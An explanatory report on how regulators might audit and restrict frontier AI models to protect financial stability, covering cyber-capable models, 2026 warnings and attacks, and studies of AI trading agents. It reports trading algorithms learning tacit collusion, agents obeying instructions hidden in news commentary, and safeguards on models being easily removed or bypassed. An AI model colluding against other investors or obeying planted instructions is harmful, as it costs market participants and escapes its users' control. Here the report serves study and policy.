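# Regulatory powers to audit and restrict highly capable AI systems, and their use to protect financial stability

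## What would it mean to audit and restrict AI systems above a capability threshold?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models, and each has mostly decided for itself when a model is fit for release. Several governments, many researchers and some of the companies now propose that a public authority should inspect the most capable models and, if it finds a serious danger, hold back their release, limit who can use them or take them off the market.

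Financial authorities took up the question in 2026, mainly because payments, lending and trading all run on software, and the newest AI models are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors before their meetings of 31 August and 1 September. He warned that frontier AI may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, and asked authorities to support safe and responsible release of models (FSB, 2026). However, most financial regulators have very little legal say over the release of models.

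### Threshold, audit and restriction power

The proposal has three parts. A capability threshold determines which models and developers the rules cover. In an audit, someone independent of the developer establishes facts about a model or the developer's safety practices. A restriction power is the legal authority to act on those facts.

Thresholds, audits and restrictions can each exist without the others. A law can set a threshold that triggers only a duty to file reports. An agency can audit a model by invitation, with no power to act on what it finds. A government can order a model out of service with no threshold in law and little auditing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) similarly says that a threshold determines only who is covered, and that it may trigger disclosure, outside assessment or the reporting of harmful incidents. It advises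 lawmakers to decide what they want to achieve before they choose a threshold.

Much of the vocabulary for auditing and restricting highly capable AI comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a July 2023 white paper by 24 contributors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives three reasons why ordinary regulation would struggle: dangerous abilities can appear in a model without its developer expecting them, nobody can reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models spread fast through theft, leaks or imitation. It argues that rules covering only the use of models in sensitive sectors therefore come too late, and that regulators also need to oversee development and release.

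The paper's proposals range from voluntary certification, through audits and fines, to licences. Under a licensing regime, a developer could not widely release a frontier model, and perhaps could not train one, without government permission, much as a drug company cannot sell an untested drug. The paper considers licensing training as well because thieves can steal a model before release and developers use models internally long before the public sees them. It argues that licensing suits only the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and that licensing the models of 2023 might have been too burdensome for the danger they posed. It also concedes that its definition of frontier AI is too imprecise to write into law.

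The first US measure covered only part of this. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, to make developers report to the federal government. Until officials set another threshold, the duty applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and how they protected them, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to expose its flaws. These included any tests of whether the model could discover software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. But the companies could run the tests themselves, and the reporting section gave the Secretary of Commerce no power to stop a model,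 whatever the reports contained.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, as the White House (2025) later confirmed to the Speaker of the House. A replacement of sorts, Executive Order 14409, came on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to build a classified test of cyber capability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

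The new order sets a threshold with a voluntary audit and no power to restrict. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer may decline to take part. It also describes cases where auditing and restriction occurred separately. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US standards agency, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after release, so this auditing rests on the developers' consent. In June 2026, the same administration that disclaimed licensing required Anthropic to suspend access to frontier AI with advanced cyber capabilities, although the threshold under the new order was not due until August.

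The European Union has put all three parts into one statute, the AI Act. In the European Commission's text, Article 51 sets the threshold, Article 92 covers evaluations of models by the Commission or experts it appoints, and Article 93 covers what the Commission may ask of a developer afterwards.

### From conditions to withdrawal

"Restriction" covers measures of very different weight. In rough order, from the mildest:

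- Conditions on use. The developer may release the model but must add safeguards, such as further training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.
- Delay. The same model comes out later, once tests are satisfactory or once other people have had time to prepare.
- Limits on access. Only approved users get the model. The "trusted partners" of the 2026 US order are an example, although there the developer's participation is voluntary.
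- Suspension. People who already use the model lose it, at least for a time.
- Withdrawal. The developer takes the model off the market for good.

Some measures are milder than those listed above. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes an approach borrowed from bank supervision, in which officials begin with informal guidance and escalate only if necessary. Similarly, in the EU, if a developer offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The strictest measure, going beyond withdrawal, would be to refuse permission to train the model.

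The order is only rough, since a six-month delay for every customer could easily cost a developer more than a two-day suspension. Delay also has a benefit for finance that the harsher measures may lack, because Wills suggests that supervisors could sequence releases to give safety-critical institutions time to adapt before a new capability becomes widely available. For a bank, adapting would largely mean repairing its software before attackers get the same tool.

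Another weakness of suspension and withdrawal is that they work only while the developer still controls the model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues recount that within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of the terms. Anyone with a copy could keep running the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model from the start, so only the restrictions that an authority imposes before release have real force.

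### Restricting a model and restricting its use

All of the measures above are model-level restrictions, which act on the developer and so change what everyone can obtain. A financial regulator can impose narrower, use-level restrictions, which govern how the firms it oversees use a model. For example, it could prohibit a bank from letting a model approve payments unsupervised, or require a broker to have a way to shut the model off. The model would remain available to everyone else.

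The choice between them depends on where the danger comes from. A rule for banks directly addresses the risk that they will rely too heavily on the same AI, or let it trade in ways they do not understand. But restricting banks' use of a frontier model does not stop a criminal from using it to break into a bank. It may even do harm, since the bank's security staff could use the model to find the flaws first. In line with this, the 2026 US order directs officials to help community banks, among others, get access to cyber defence tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

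Financial regulators' powers over AI are almost necessarily use-level, because their authority covers financial firms. For example, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has restricted the proportion of risky mortgages that banks take on, through a recommendation to the regulators who supervise lenders. Those regulators must carry out such a recommendation or explain publicly why not, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee*. The committee can make only general recommendations to other bodies. The comply-or-explain process does not cover an AI developer that is not a financial firm.

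### What financial stability is, and who looks after it

Financial stability is the ability of the financial system as a whole, rather than any one bank, to keep providing payments, credit and trading through shocks. The Bank of England's *What is financial stability?* describes how weakness in one area can spread or multiply until it disrupts the services that households and businesses rely on, as happened in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. These services also depend on suppliers outside finance. The Bank's *Review of the analytical framework supporting financial policy* lists technology and data services in their supply chain, so a software flaw can become a concern for a central bank.

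Regulators therefore use microprudential supervision to check that each firm is sound, and macroprudential policy to look for risks that build up across the system, including risks that no single firm has reason to notice. If every bank chooses the same software supplier for good reasons, a supervisor who inspects the banks one at a time will find nothing wrong, yet a single failure at the supplier can stop all of them. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England says that macroprudential policy depends on the supervision of single firms, but that "micro alone isn't enough".

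Five authorities come up again and again in this debate:

- The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 and other major financial centres. It agrees common policy but cannot compel anyone to follow it.
- The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, does both jobs. Its Financial Policy Committee watches the system, and its Prudential Regulation Authority supervises around 1,500 firms, by the count in the Bank of England's *Financial stability*.
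- The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches the EU's financial system as a whole and issues warnings and recommendations.
- The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) gathers the heads of the US financial regulators under the Treasury Secretary to identify threats to the system.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US securities markets and the firms that operate in them.

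Financial authorities and AI regulators mean different things by "systemic risk", which causes confusion. In finance, it is the danger that trouble spreads through the whole system. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, quotes an EU definition, "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the wider economy, and stresses that failures cascade from within, through the dependencies between institutions. The AI Act uses the term much more broadly, and the risk need not involve a bank. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as a risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large.

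A system can present systemic risk under the AI Act without presenting it in the financial sense, and vice versa. A model that helps a novice make a biological weapon presents systemic risk under the Act, regardless of its effect on banks. An old credit-scoring program that every lender uses might present systemic risk in the financial sense, but it has none of the advanced capabilities that the Act's definition requires.

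Carey objects that the AI Act made "systemic risk" a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models will do, and then sorted models into just two classes, those with systemic risk and those without. The second criticism seems overstated for restriction, since a model is either in the regime or outside it, but the measures available for models in it range from mitigation to recall. The first criticism is harder to answer, because the Act's definition gives an auditor investigating systemic risk little help in deciding what to measure.

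### One model from start to finish

A hypothetical developer, Alder, plans to train a model called Heron in a country where all three parts are in force. The legislature has set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training, because people often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Alder calculates that Heron will exceed the threshold and notifies the AI authority. Under Belfield's scheme, Alder might also have to submit a structured case that the training run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do. If Heron had fallen just below the threshold, the authority could still have decided to apply the rules to it, a power that the European Commission has under the AI Act.

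After training ends and Alder runs its own tests, the authority appoints outside experts, who send Heron requests through a software interface and read source code if necessary. Suppose they find that Heron can combine several small flaws in a widely used payments program into a working break-in. They report how often it succeeds, how much human help it needs and whether Alder's safeguards stop it. The authority then decides whether these findings make Heron too dangerous to release.

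The authority could ask for more tests, better safeguards or further training, the options Belfield lists for a regulator at the point of release. Suppose it orders a sixty-day delay, during which only the maker of the payments program and a few large banks may use Heron, to find and fix the flaws. Alder can then release the model generally, on condition that it monitors for misuse. If someone shows three months later that the safeguards fail, the authority can suspend the model, and Alder can contest the suspension in court.

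The banking regulator has made none of these decisions. It can set a deadline for banks to install the repaired software and forbid them to let Heron approve payments, but it learns of the break-in only if the AI authority shares the finding. Under the US order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency would determine whether Heron was a covered model, Alder would choose whether to hand it over, and the order would give nobody the power to stop the release.

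## Why do financial authorities see frontier models as a cyber threat to the whole system?

Hackers have attacked banks for decades, and financial authorities worried about the threat before the current models existed. In a survey reported in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), 82% of respondents put a cyberattack among their top five risks to the UK financial system. They answered in the first half of the year, before developers announced the latest models.

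Most cyberattacks have harmed only the institution they hit. According to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the stability of the wider financial system depends on attacks being expensive to mount, seldom succeeding and seldom overlapping. A model that finds software flaws quickly and cheaply could weaken all three conditions.

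### From a software flaw to a bank run

The threat begins with frontier models' ability to find software flaws in large numbers. Finding a serious flaw in widely used software used to take scarce specialists a long time, so a bank's security team could rank flaws as they came to light, fix the worst and leave the rest for later. The Bank of England reports that by 22 May 2026 Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to identify 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse, and that Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in a single month, around 20 times its normal rate. A candidate flaw may turn out to be a false alarm, and Anthropic had disclosed only 1,596 of them to the people who maintain the software, but somebody still has to check the rest.

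Frontier models also leave defenders less time to repair flaws. By convention, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the supplier privately and waits, often for 90 days, before publishing it. Even after publication, experts used to need days or weeks to turn the flaw into a working attack, and banks relied on that time to test and install repairs. The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) puts the time a frontier model needs at minutes or hours.

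A bank cannot install every software patch on the day it arrives, because a patch can break something else and regulators require banks to test changes first. The ESRB warns that if too many critical patches arrive together, a bank may have to choose between delaying some, which leaves it exposed, and cutting back its tests, which risks an outage.

Patching can do damage even without an attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, causing an outage that cost the Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion, according to estimates the ESRB cites. The Bank of England expects more errors and disruption from patching in all three of its scenarios for frontier AI, including the one in which defenders stay ahead of attackers.

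The trouble spreads beyond one bank because banks use the same cloud companies, operating systems and open-source components, and a flaw in any of these exposes all of them on the same day. A supplier may be unable to help every client at once, or may shut down a shared service as a precaution. The FSB speech *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* gives the example of a Google Cloud failure in London that disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at Revolut, a financial app, along with services at several other institutions.

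Some parts of the financial system also have no ready substitute. Banks and traders depend on a few clearing and settlement systems, which work out who owes what and transfer the money and securities. If one of these systems stops, firms waiting for money may be unable to pay what they owe to others, even if every firm in the chain is solvent.

Finally, an incident can spread through a loss of confidence. While it is under way, depositors and lenders cannot easily tell which institutions are sound, so they may pull their money out of any that look weak. In the mildest of three hypothetical scenarios in the ESRB note, criminals attack smaller institutions and most banks lose little, yet customers of small banks still move their deposits to large ones. In the harshest, a hostile state disrupts payment, clearing and settlement systems at the same time and spreads false information to deepen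 the panic. The British government's National Risk Register describes a similar worst case, according to Martin's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (2026), in which attackers destroy financial data, restoring the systems could take years, and people who no longer trust their account balances withdraw money on a large scale.

Patch counts and past outages support the early steps in this chain well. The later steps have less evidence and rest mostly on scenarios, to which the ESRB expressly assigns no likelihood.

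### How the concern spread in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair critical software before attackers had a comparable tool. OpenAI set up a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cyber model. The ESRB explains that developers trained these models to write good code, and that the models became skilled at finding software weaknesses as a side effect. It infers that other developers would soon have similar models, and that a model trained specifically to find weaknesses could do better still.

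Central bankers and regulators wanted to know more about Mythos, but few of them could examine it. PYMNTS's *ECB Governor Sounds Warnings on AI and Stablecoins* reports a concern that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had so little access to the model. In a joint statement in May, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (which regulates conduct in UK financial markets) and the Treasury told firms to make sure their boards understood the risk, fix flaws faster, keep track of third-party software and prepare for recovery.

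Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave the authorities stronger evidence than the developers' own claims. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average, and the newest models of spring 2026 completed all of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished a separate technical challenge in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert.

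However, nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the Bank of England does not treat the results as proof that a model could reliably break into a well-defended bank. It also cites work by METR, an independent evaluator, which suggests that the most advanced models still struggled to operate reliably and covertly in more demanding conditions. The Bank is acting anyway because models are improving quickly and have already overcome several limits that experts thought important.

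After its members met in London on 1 June, the FSB (2026) said that the new models "may sharply increase cyber risks", and that firms could add to the problems by patching hastily or badly. The ESRB raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. It adopted a formal warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July (ESRB, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026). On the same day, the Bank of England published its report and the European Central Bank published a letter asking the largest euro area banks for an action plan by 31 October.

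The ESRB and the Bank of England agree on most of how frontier models create this threat but differ on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The ESRB sees a "decisive" advantage for attackers in the short to medium term. A bank has to keep its services running, test its changes, wait for its suppliers and work with old systems that are hard to secure, while an attacker has none of these burdens. In the longer term, the ESRB expects defenders to gain more from the technology than attackers, as they did from earlier technologies.

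The Bank of England is less sure that attackers are currently ahead. In July 2026 developers either limited their strongest models to trusted users or released them with safeguards, and heavy use was expensive, so the Bank thinks defenders may for the moment find frontier AI easier to use than attackers do. Geography might explain part of the disagreement, because EU institutions had little access to the models and lost it in June, when Anthropic suspended access to comply with US export controls.

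The Bank does not expect the defenders' advantage to last. It cites evidence that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by only four to eight months, and that users can often remove their safeguards easily. It also points to stolen accounts, leaked models and ways around the safeguards. Limits on access would therefore give banks and their suppliers time to make repairs, but would not prevent misuse indefinitely. How much the limits help depends on how fast those repairs are made.

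### What Bailey asked the G20 to do

Before Andrew Bailey wrote to the G20 as chair of the FSB, he wrote to the chair of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee on 9 July as governor of the Bank of England. In that letter, Bailey (2026) said that people seemed so far to have used the models mainly for good, to find and repair flaws. He also wrote that "some level of restricted access is an important component of managing the risks", but did not say who should decide on restrictions or under what law.

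The two-page G20 letter, which the FSB published on 31 August, covers government debt, private lending and stock market borrowing as well as AI. Its request on AI is broad. According to the FSB's press release (2026), Bailey wants governments to prioritise whatever action is appropriate to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment". Martin adds that Bailey said many countries still lack safeguards over the development, release and deployment of advanced models, and wanted governments to work together to close those gaps.

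The press release names no specific power to audit or restrict a model. A government could meet the request with a licensing law or with a voluntary arrangement in which developers release their models in stages, as Anthropic had done with Glasswing. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* describes the request as a call for "coordinated protocols", which is firmer than the FSB's own wording. The FSB promised only to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

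Bailey was more specific about financial firms, over which his members do have authority. According to Regulation Tomorrow's (2026) summary of the letter, he wanted firms to manage software flaws better, ensure that their critical technology suppliers could withstand disruption, and be able to rebuild important systems and data from "bare metal". A bare-metal rebuild starts from empty machines, on the assumption that nothing on the old ones can be trusted. This ability directly addresses the worst case in the National Risk Register and would help whether or not a frontier model had caused the damage.

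### The attacks of autumn 2026

When Bailey's letter appeared, companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, but widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws had "not yet been observed", Martin reported on 1 September. The position was much the same on 3 November, when Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents as he launched its annual report. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on, had received more than a thousand fixes in the previous month. Horne blamed old weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now exploit at scale, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

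Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, with victims in several sectors. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined widely available security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The use of open models fits the Bank of England's expectation that the technology would spread, although the NCSC did not suggest that these models matched Mythos.

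The same findings also count against the more alarming versions of the concern. The NCSC stressed that the attackers had exploited only familiar weaknesses, and that their tools gave them nothing they could not already get. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reported the centre's view that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The autumn's attacks therefore support the claim that AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous, but they do not show criminals using frontier models to discover unknown flaws in the software that banks share.

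Basic security would clearly have done more against the attacks of that autumn than restricting any one frontier model, particularly where the attackers ran open models, which nobody can withdraw. This might be a reason for governments to concentrate on basic security and leave the models alone. But basic security includes prompt patching, which is harder when many new flaws appear. Victims are also least likely to notice and report attacks through unknown flaws, so the absence of such attacks from the NCSC's account is weaker evidence than it looks.

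The NCSC changed its tone within a week. On 1 December it told organisations to reassess their cyber risk, after two models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, which had no planted flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the centre called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". But this was still a test result, and the centre gave familiar practical advice to expose less to the internet and patch within hours.

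The largest financial loss of the autumn is a poor example of the cyber threat that authorities see in frontier models. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Binance's investigators said the hackers had prepared for months and taken over an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal said that the tool was Binance's own and that the other steps needed no AI (The Jerusalem Post, 2026, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*).

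If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence of what frontier models do for attackers and stronger evidence of the risk when financial firms connect AI to valuable systems without enough protection. A regulator could address that risk with rules on how firms use AI. The theft was a heavy loss at a crypto firm, so it most resembles the ESRB's mildest scenario, in which such firms suffer first and the wider system keeps working.

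On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, Newsweek, 2026). Even attacks on targets other than banks matter to finance, because payments and trading stop if the power or telephone networks fail.

### The cryptography statement of 5 December

On the same day, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a different kind of flaw. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Banks rely on cryptography to keep messages secret and prove who sent them whenever they move money or let a customer log in. The companies did not say which methods were weak. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses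 did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

A weakness in cryptography is an extreme case of the shared-software problem. The flaw is in the mathematics, so every product that uses the method has it, and the method must be replaced everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing it in their own systems several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Banks will probably find the change harder because they have older systems and many suppliers. In July the Bank of England had advised firms to start planning for post-quantum cryptography and to map where they used the old kind, and warned that a firm would be only as safe as the suppliers behind its important services.

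The episode also showed on a small scale that confidence can move without an attack. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of confusing announcements. On Monday, Anthropic said that its models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical, and the joint statement later described it as unrelated. On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency urged an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades, while a separate official statement the same day denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

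By that Saturday, an American official felt the need to say that "bank accounts are not being drained". There was no sign of a run on banks, and cryptocurrency prices fall sharply for many reasons, so the week's events do not confirm the last step in the authorities' argument. But they suggest that a regulator might have to deal with frightened investors before any criminal has used the flaw and before officials can safely explain it.

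For now the protection is mostly secrecy. The two companies have restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models. Secrecy works only until someone else makes the same discovery, and two laboratories had already found such weaknesses separately. The models were also unreleased, so an authority whose powers began only at release would have had no right to learn about the findings. The US government knew about them because the companies told it.

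## Could AI agents destabilise markets through their own trading?

An AI agent can also harm the financial system through its own trading. Computers have traded automatically for decades, and in the Flash Crash of May 2010 trading algorithms helped to wipe nearly $1 trillion off US shares before prices recovered within the hour. Those algorithms followed fixed rules, whereas newer agents use language models to read the news, choose trades and place orders. Ordinary investors can now use these agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a report by the broker Robinhood of more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026.

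A capability threshold helps against this danger only if more capable models make it worse. Two analyses from 2025 give some reason to doubt that they do, because they trace the danger mostly to weaknesses that finance already has. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, argue that AI works through existing channels: malicious use, synchronised behaviour, speed and what they call wrong-way risk. Wrong-way risk arises because firms give AI harder tasks as it succeeds at easy ones, until they depend on it in a crisis. Each crisis is different, so past data are least useful to the AI when its decisions matter most.

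A report by the ESRB's scientific committee, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar view. It matched eleven features of current AI to five familiar sources of systemic risk: debts that fall due faster than assets can be sold, exposure to the same shock, links between institutions, services without a substitute, and borrowing. The difficulty of monitoring AI adds to all five, while uniform models and concentration among suppliers each add to four. The exercise does not estimate how strong these connections are. The report concludes that the risks come from how firms and societies choose to use AI, which favours rules on use over restrictions on models.

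### Collusion without an agreement

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), the best-known experiment on AI traders, used very simple ones. It simulated a market in which two speculators know what an asset is worth and the other participants do not. Each round, each speculator decides how heavily to trade on that knowledge. Large orders push the price towards the true value, which shrinks the profit for both. Speculators who compete therefore trade more heavily, and earn less in total, than a cartel would.

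Each speculator was a Q-learning algorithm, which keeps a table of estimated profits for every possible order in every situation. It usually places the order with the highest estimate, sometimes tries one at random, and updates the estimate based on the result. The algorithms could not communicate. Their only inputs were the last price, the asset's last value and its current value, so each table had 46,500 entries.

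Dou and colleagues measured collusion as

(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit),

which is zero under full competition and one for a perfect cartel. The algorithms settled above zero in a wide range of market conditions. Prices became less informative, and the market became less liquid, meaning that an order of a given size moved the price further.

The algorithms came to collude in two ways. When there was little random trading and prices followed the asset's value only loosely, they learned to hold back as long as the price stayed near the level they expected. If it strayed, they all traded aggressively for a while, which punished any algorithm that had stopped holding back. In other markets, they colluded because of a flaw in how they learned. Aggressive trading gave more variable profits, so sooner or later it had a run of bad luck. The algorithm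 then dropped the strategy and never learned that it was a good one. Cautious strategies survived, and the algorithms ended up acting like a cartel.

Greater capability affects the two routes differently. Giving the algorithms more information about past trading strengthened the first, but a better learner might escape the second by testing the strategies it had abandoned. Dou and colleagues doubt that any firm would upgrade to such a learner, because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would vanish. But the first firm to upgrade would gain until the others caught up, so their argument requires competing firms to pass up that gain.

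Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper's abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent. The objection is fair, and it matters in law because a prosecutor would have trouble finding an offence. But other investors lose the same amount of money whatever the behaviour is called.

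A threshold designed for frontier models would miss these algorithms. Such collusion is also more a steady cost to other investors than a cause of crashes, although shocks do more damage in a less liquid market.

### Do AI traders follow the herd?

"Herding" has two meanings. In the narrow sense, traders ignore their own information and copy others. In the broad sense, they act alike because they use similar models or read the same news, even if they don't copy each other.

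Hansen and Lee (2025), two Federal Reserve economists, tested for herding in the narrow sense in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated an earlier experiment on 32 finance professionals, with four language models in place of the people. An asset starts at a price of 50 and may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader sees past trades and receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, then buys, sells or does nothing. In the version where only traders with a signal could tell whether there was any news, the models followed their own signal in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. The professionals herded in about 6% of decisions and the models never did.

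The models avoided herding partly by mistake, which makes this result less reassuring. In one round, most earlier traders had bought and the price stood at 62. A model with a bad signal valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell. It had ignored the earlier purchases, which probably came from informed traders. Given those purchases, the right estimate was 83, even with the bad signal. The 2026 version by Hansen and Lee reports that, with extra guidance on maximising profit, the models herded in 47% of decisions. A more capable model might take earlier trades into account without guidance, so greater capability could lead to more herding. The models in the experiment, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also far less capable than current ones.

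Regulators worry more about herding in the broad sense. Suppose ten funds each hold $100 million of the same share, and each fund's model has a one-in-five chance of misreading a certain kind of news and selling everything. Buyers can absorb $500 million of sales before the price collapses.

If the models err independently, two funds sell on average. Six or more sell after only about one in 157 such news items, and all ten sell after about one in ten million. If all ten funds use one model that always gives them the same answer, average sales are still $200 million, but either every fund sells or none does, and the price collapses after one news item in five. A supervisor who inspected any single fund would find the same error rate in both cases.

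Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for the variance of the average action of N traders:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one trader's action and ρ is the correlation between traders, after removing the part of their behaviour that corrects a wrong price. Only the first term shrinks as traders join the market. In the example, with independent models, the standard deviation of the share of funds that sell is 13 percentage points for ten funds and about 1 point for a thousand. With a correlation of one half, it is 30 points for ten funds and still 28 for a thousand.

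Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared every pair. Pairs with higher scores on general ability tests behaved more alike, while sharing a supplier made no significant difference. This is the most direct evidence that capability makes herding worse. But the 21 pairs were not independent because they came from only seven models, so the result is probably less certain than the statistics suggest.

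Acting alike can also be useful. In a market simulated by Ross and colleagues, adding AI traders brought prices closer to the asset's true value when the agents had accurate information. But when every agent received commentary falsely claiming that its estimate of fair value was 25–30% too high, pricing errors in a market with only AI traders rose to five to seven times the level with purely random traders. The most capable of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured whether they obeyed instructions hidden in the news.

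Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*. They gave 200 agents $100,000 each in pretend money to invest at live prices over seven trading days in October. Each of four model families supplied 50 agents, some isolated and some able to read each other's messages or notes. All 50 agents running Anthropic's Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day. Five that had no contact with each other bought at the same price in the same second.

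Communication increased the overlap in holdings in two of the four model families. Isolated DeepSeek agents had 14% of their money in common, on average, compared with 30–40% for those that could communicate. But agents running GPT-6.1 Sol kept 82% of their money in a fund that tracks the whole market, while DeepSeek agents kept under 1% there. This difference suggests that a market with several models would be less uniform than the correlations found by Ross and colleagues imply, although the test lasted only seven days.

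### When agents react faster than buyers

In a panic, the first bank to sell gets the best price and the last may fail. Danielsson and Uthemann reason that each bank must therefore decide quickly whether to stay or run, and that AI will decide sooner. If AI systems stay, they buy what others are selling and absorb the shock. If they run, a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. Markets would then look calmer in ordinary times but suffer worse crises, so a central bank that watched only everyday volatility might conclude that AI had made the system safer.

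Wang and Saxena estimated the effect in a simulation. They asked three models, all cheaper than the leading ones, what they would do with 300 shares in 108 market situations. They then built agents that bought and sold with the same frequencies, and had them trade a single stock alongside ordinary investors who bought when it was cheap. A large outside sale, modelled on the 2010 flash crash, lowered the price by 9.2% without any agents. With 400 agents based on a DeepSeek model, which often sold into a falling market, the price fell 17.3%. It fell 35.9% when those agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, because more of them sold before buyers could respond.

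The result depended heavily on the model and on timing. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, which did not trade on price changes alone, added nothing to the fall. Mixing three models reduced the fall to 12.8%. In a separate test with a fake headline, 400 agents on a four-minute cycle crashed the market in every run. When each agent instead had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs, but 600 agents still did so in 97%. Automatic halts that did not wait for the model's decision removed the agents' contribution to the outside crash.

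A capability threshold is a poor way to target the risks of fast trading. Wang and Saxena measured more than four minutes per decision for a popular open-source trading agent, whereas high-frequency trading programs take less than a ten-thousandth of a second. A small, cheap model may well react faster than a frontier model that reasons at length. More capable models would speed up crises if firms trusted them to sell without waiting for a person, but that depends on how firms choose to use them.

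### Manipulation that nobody ordered

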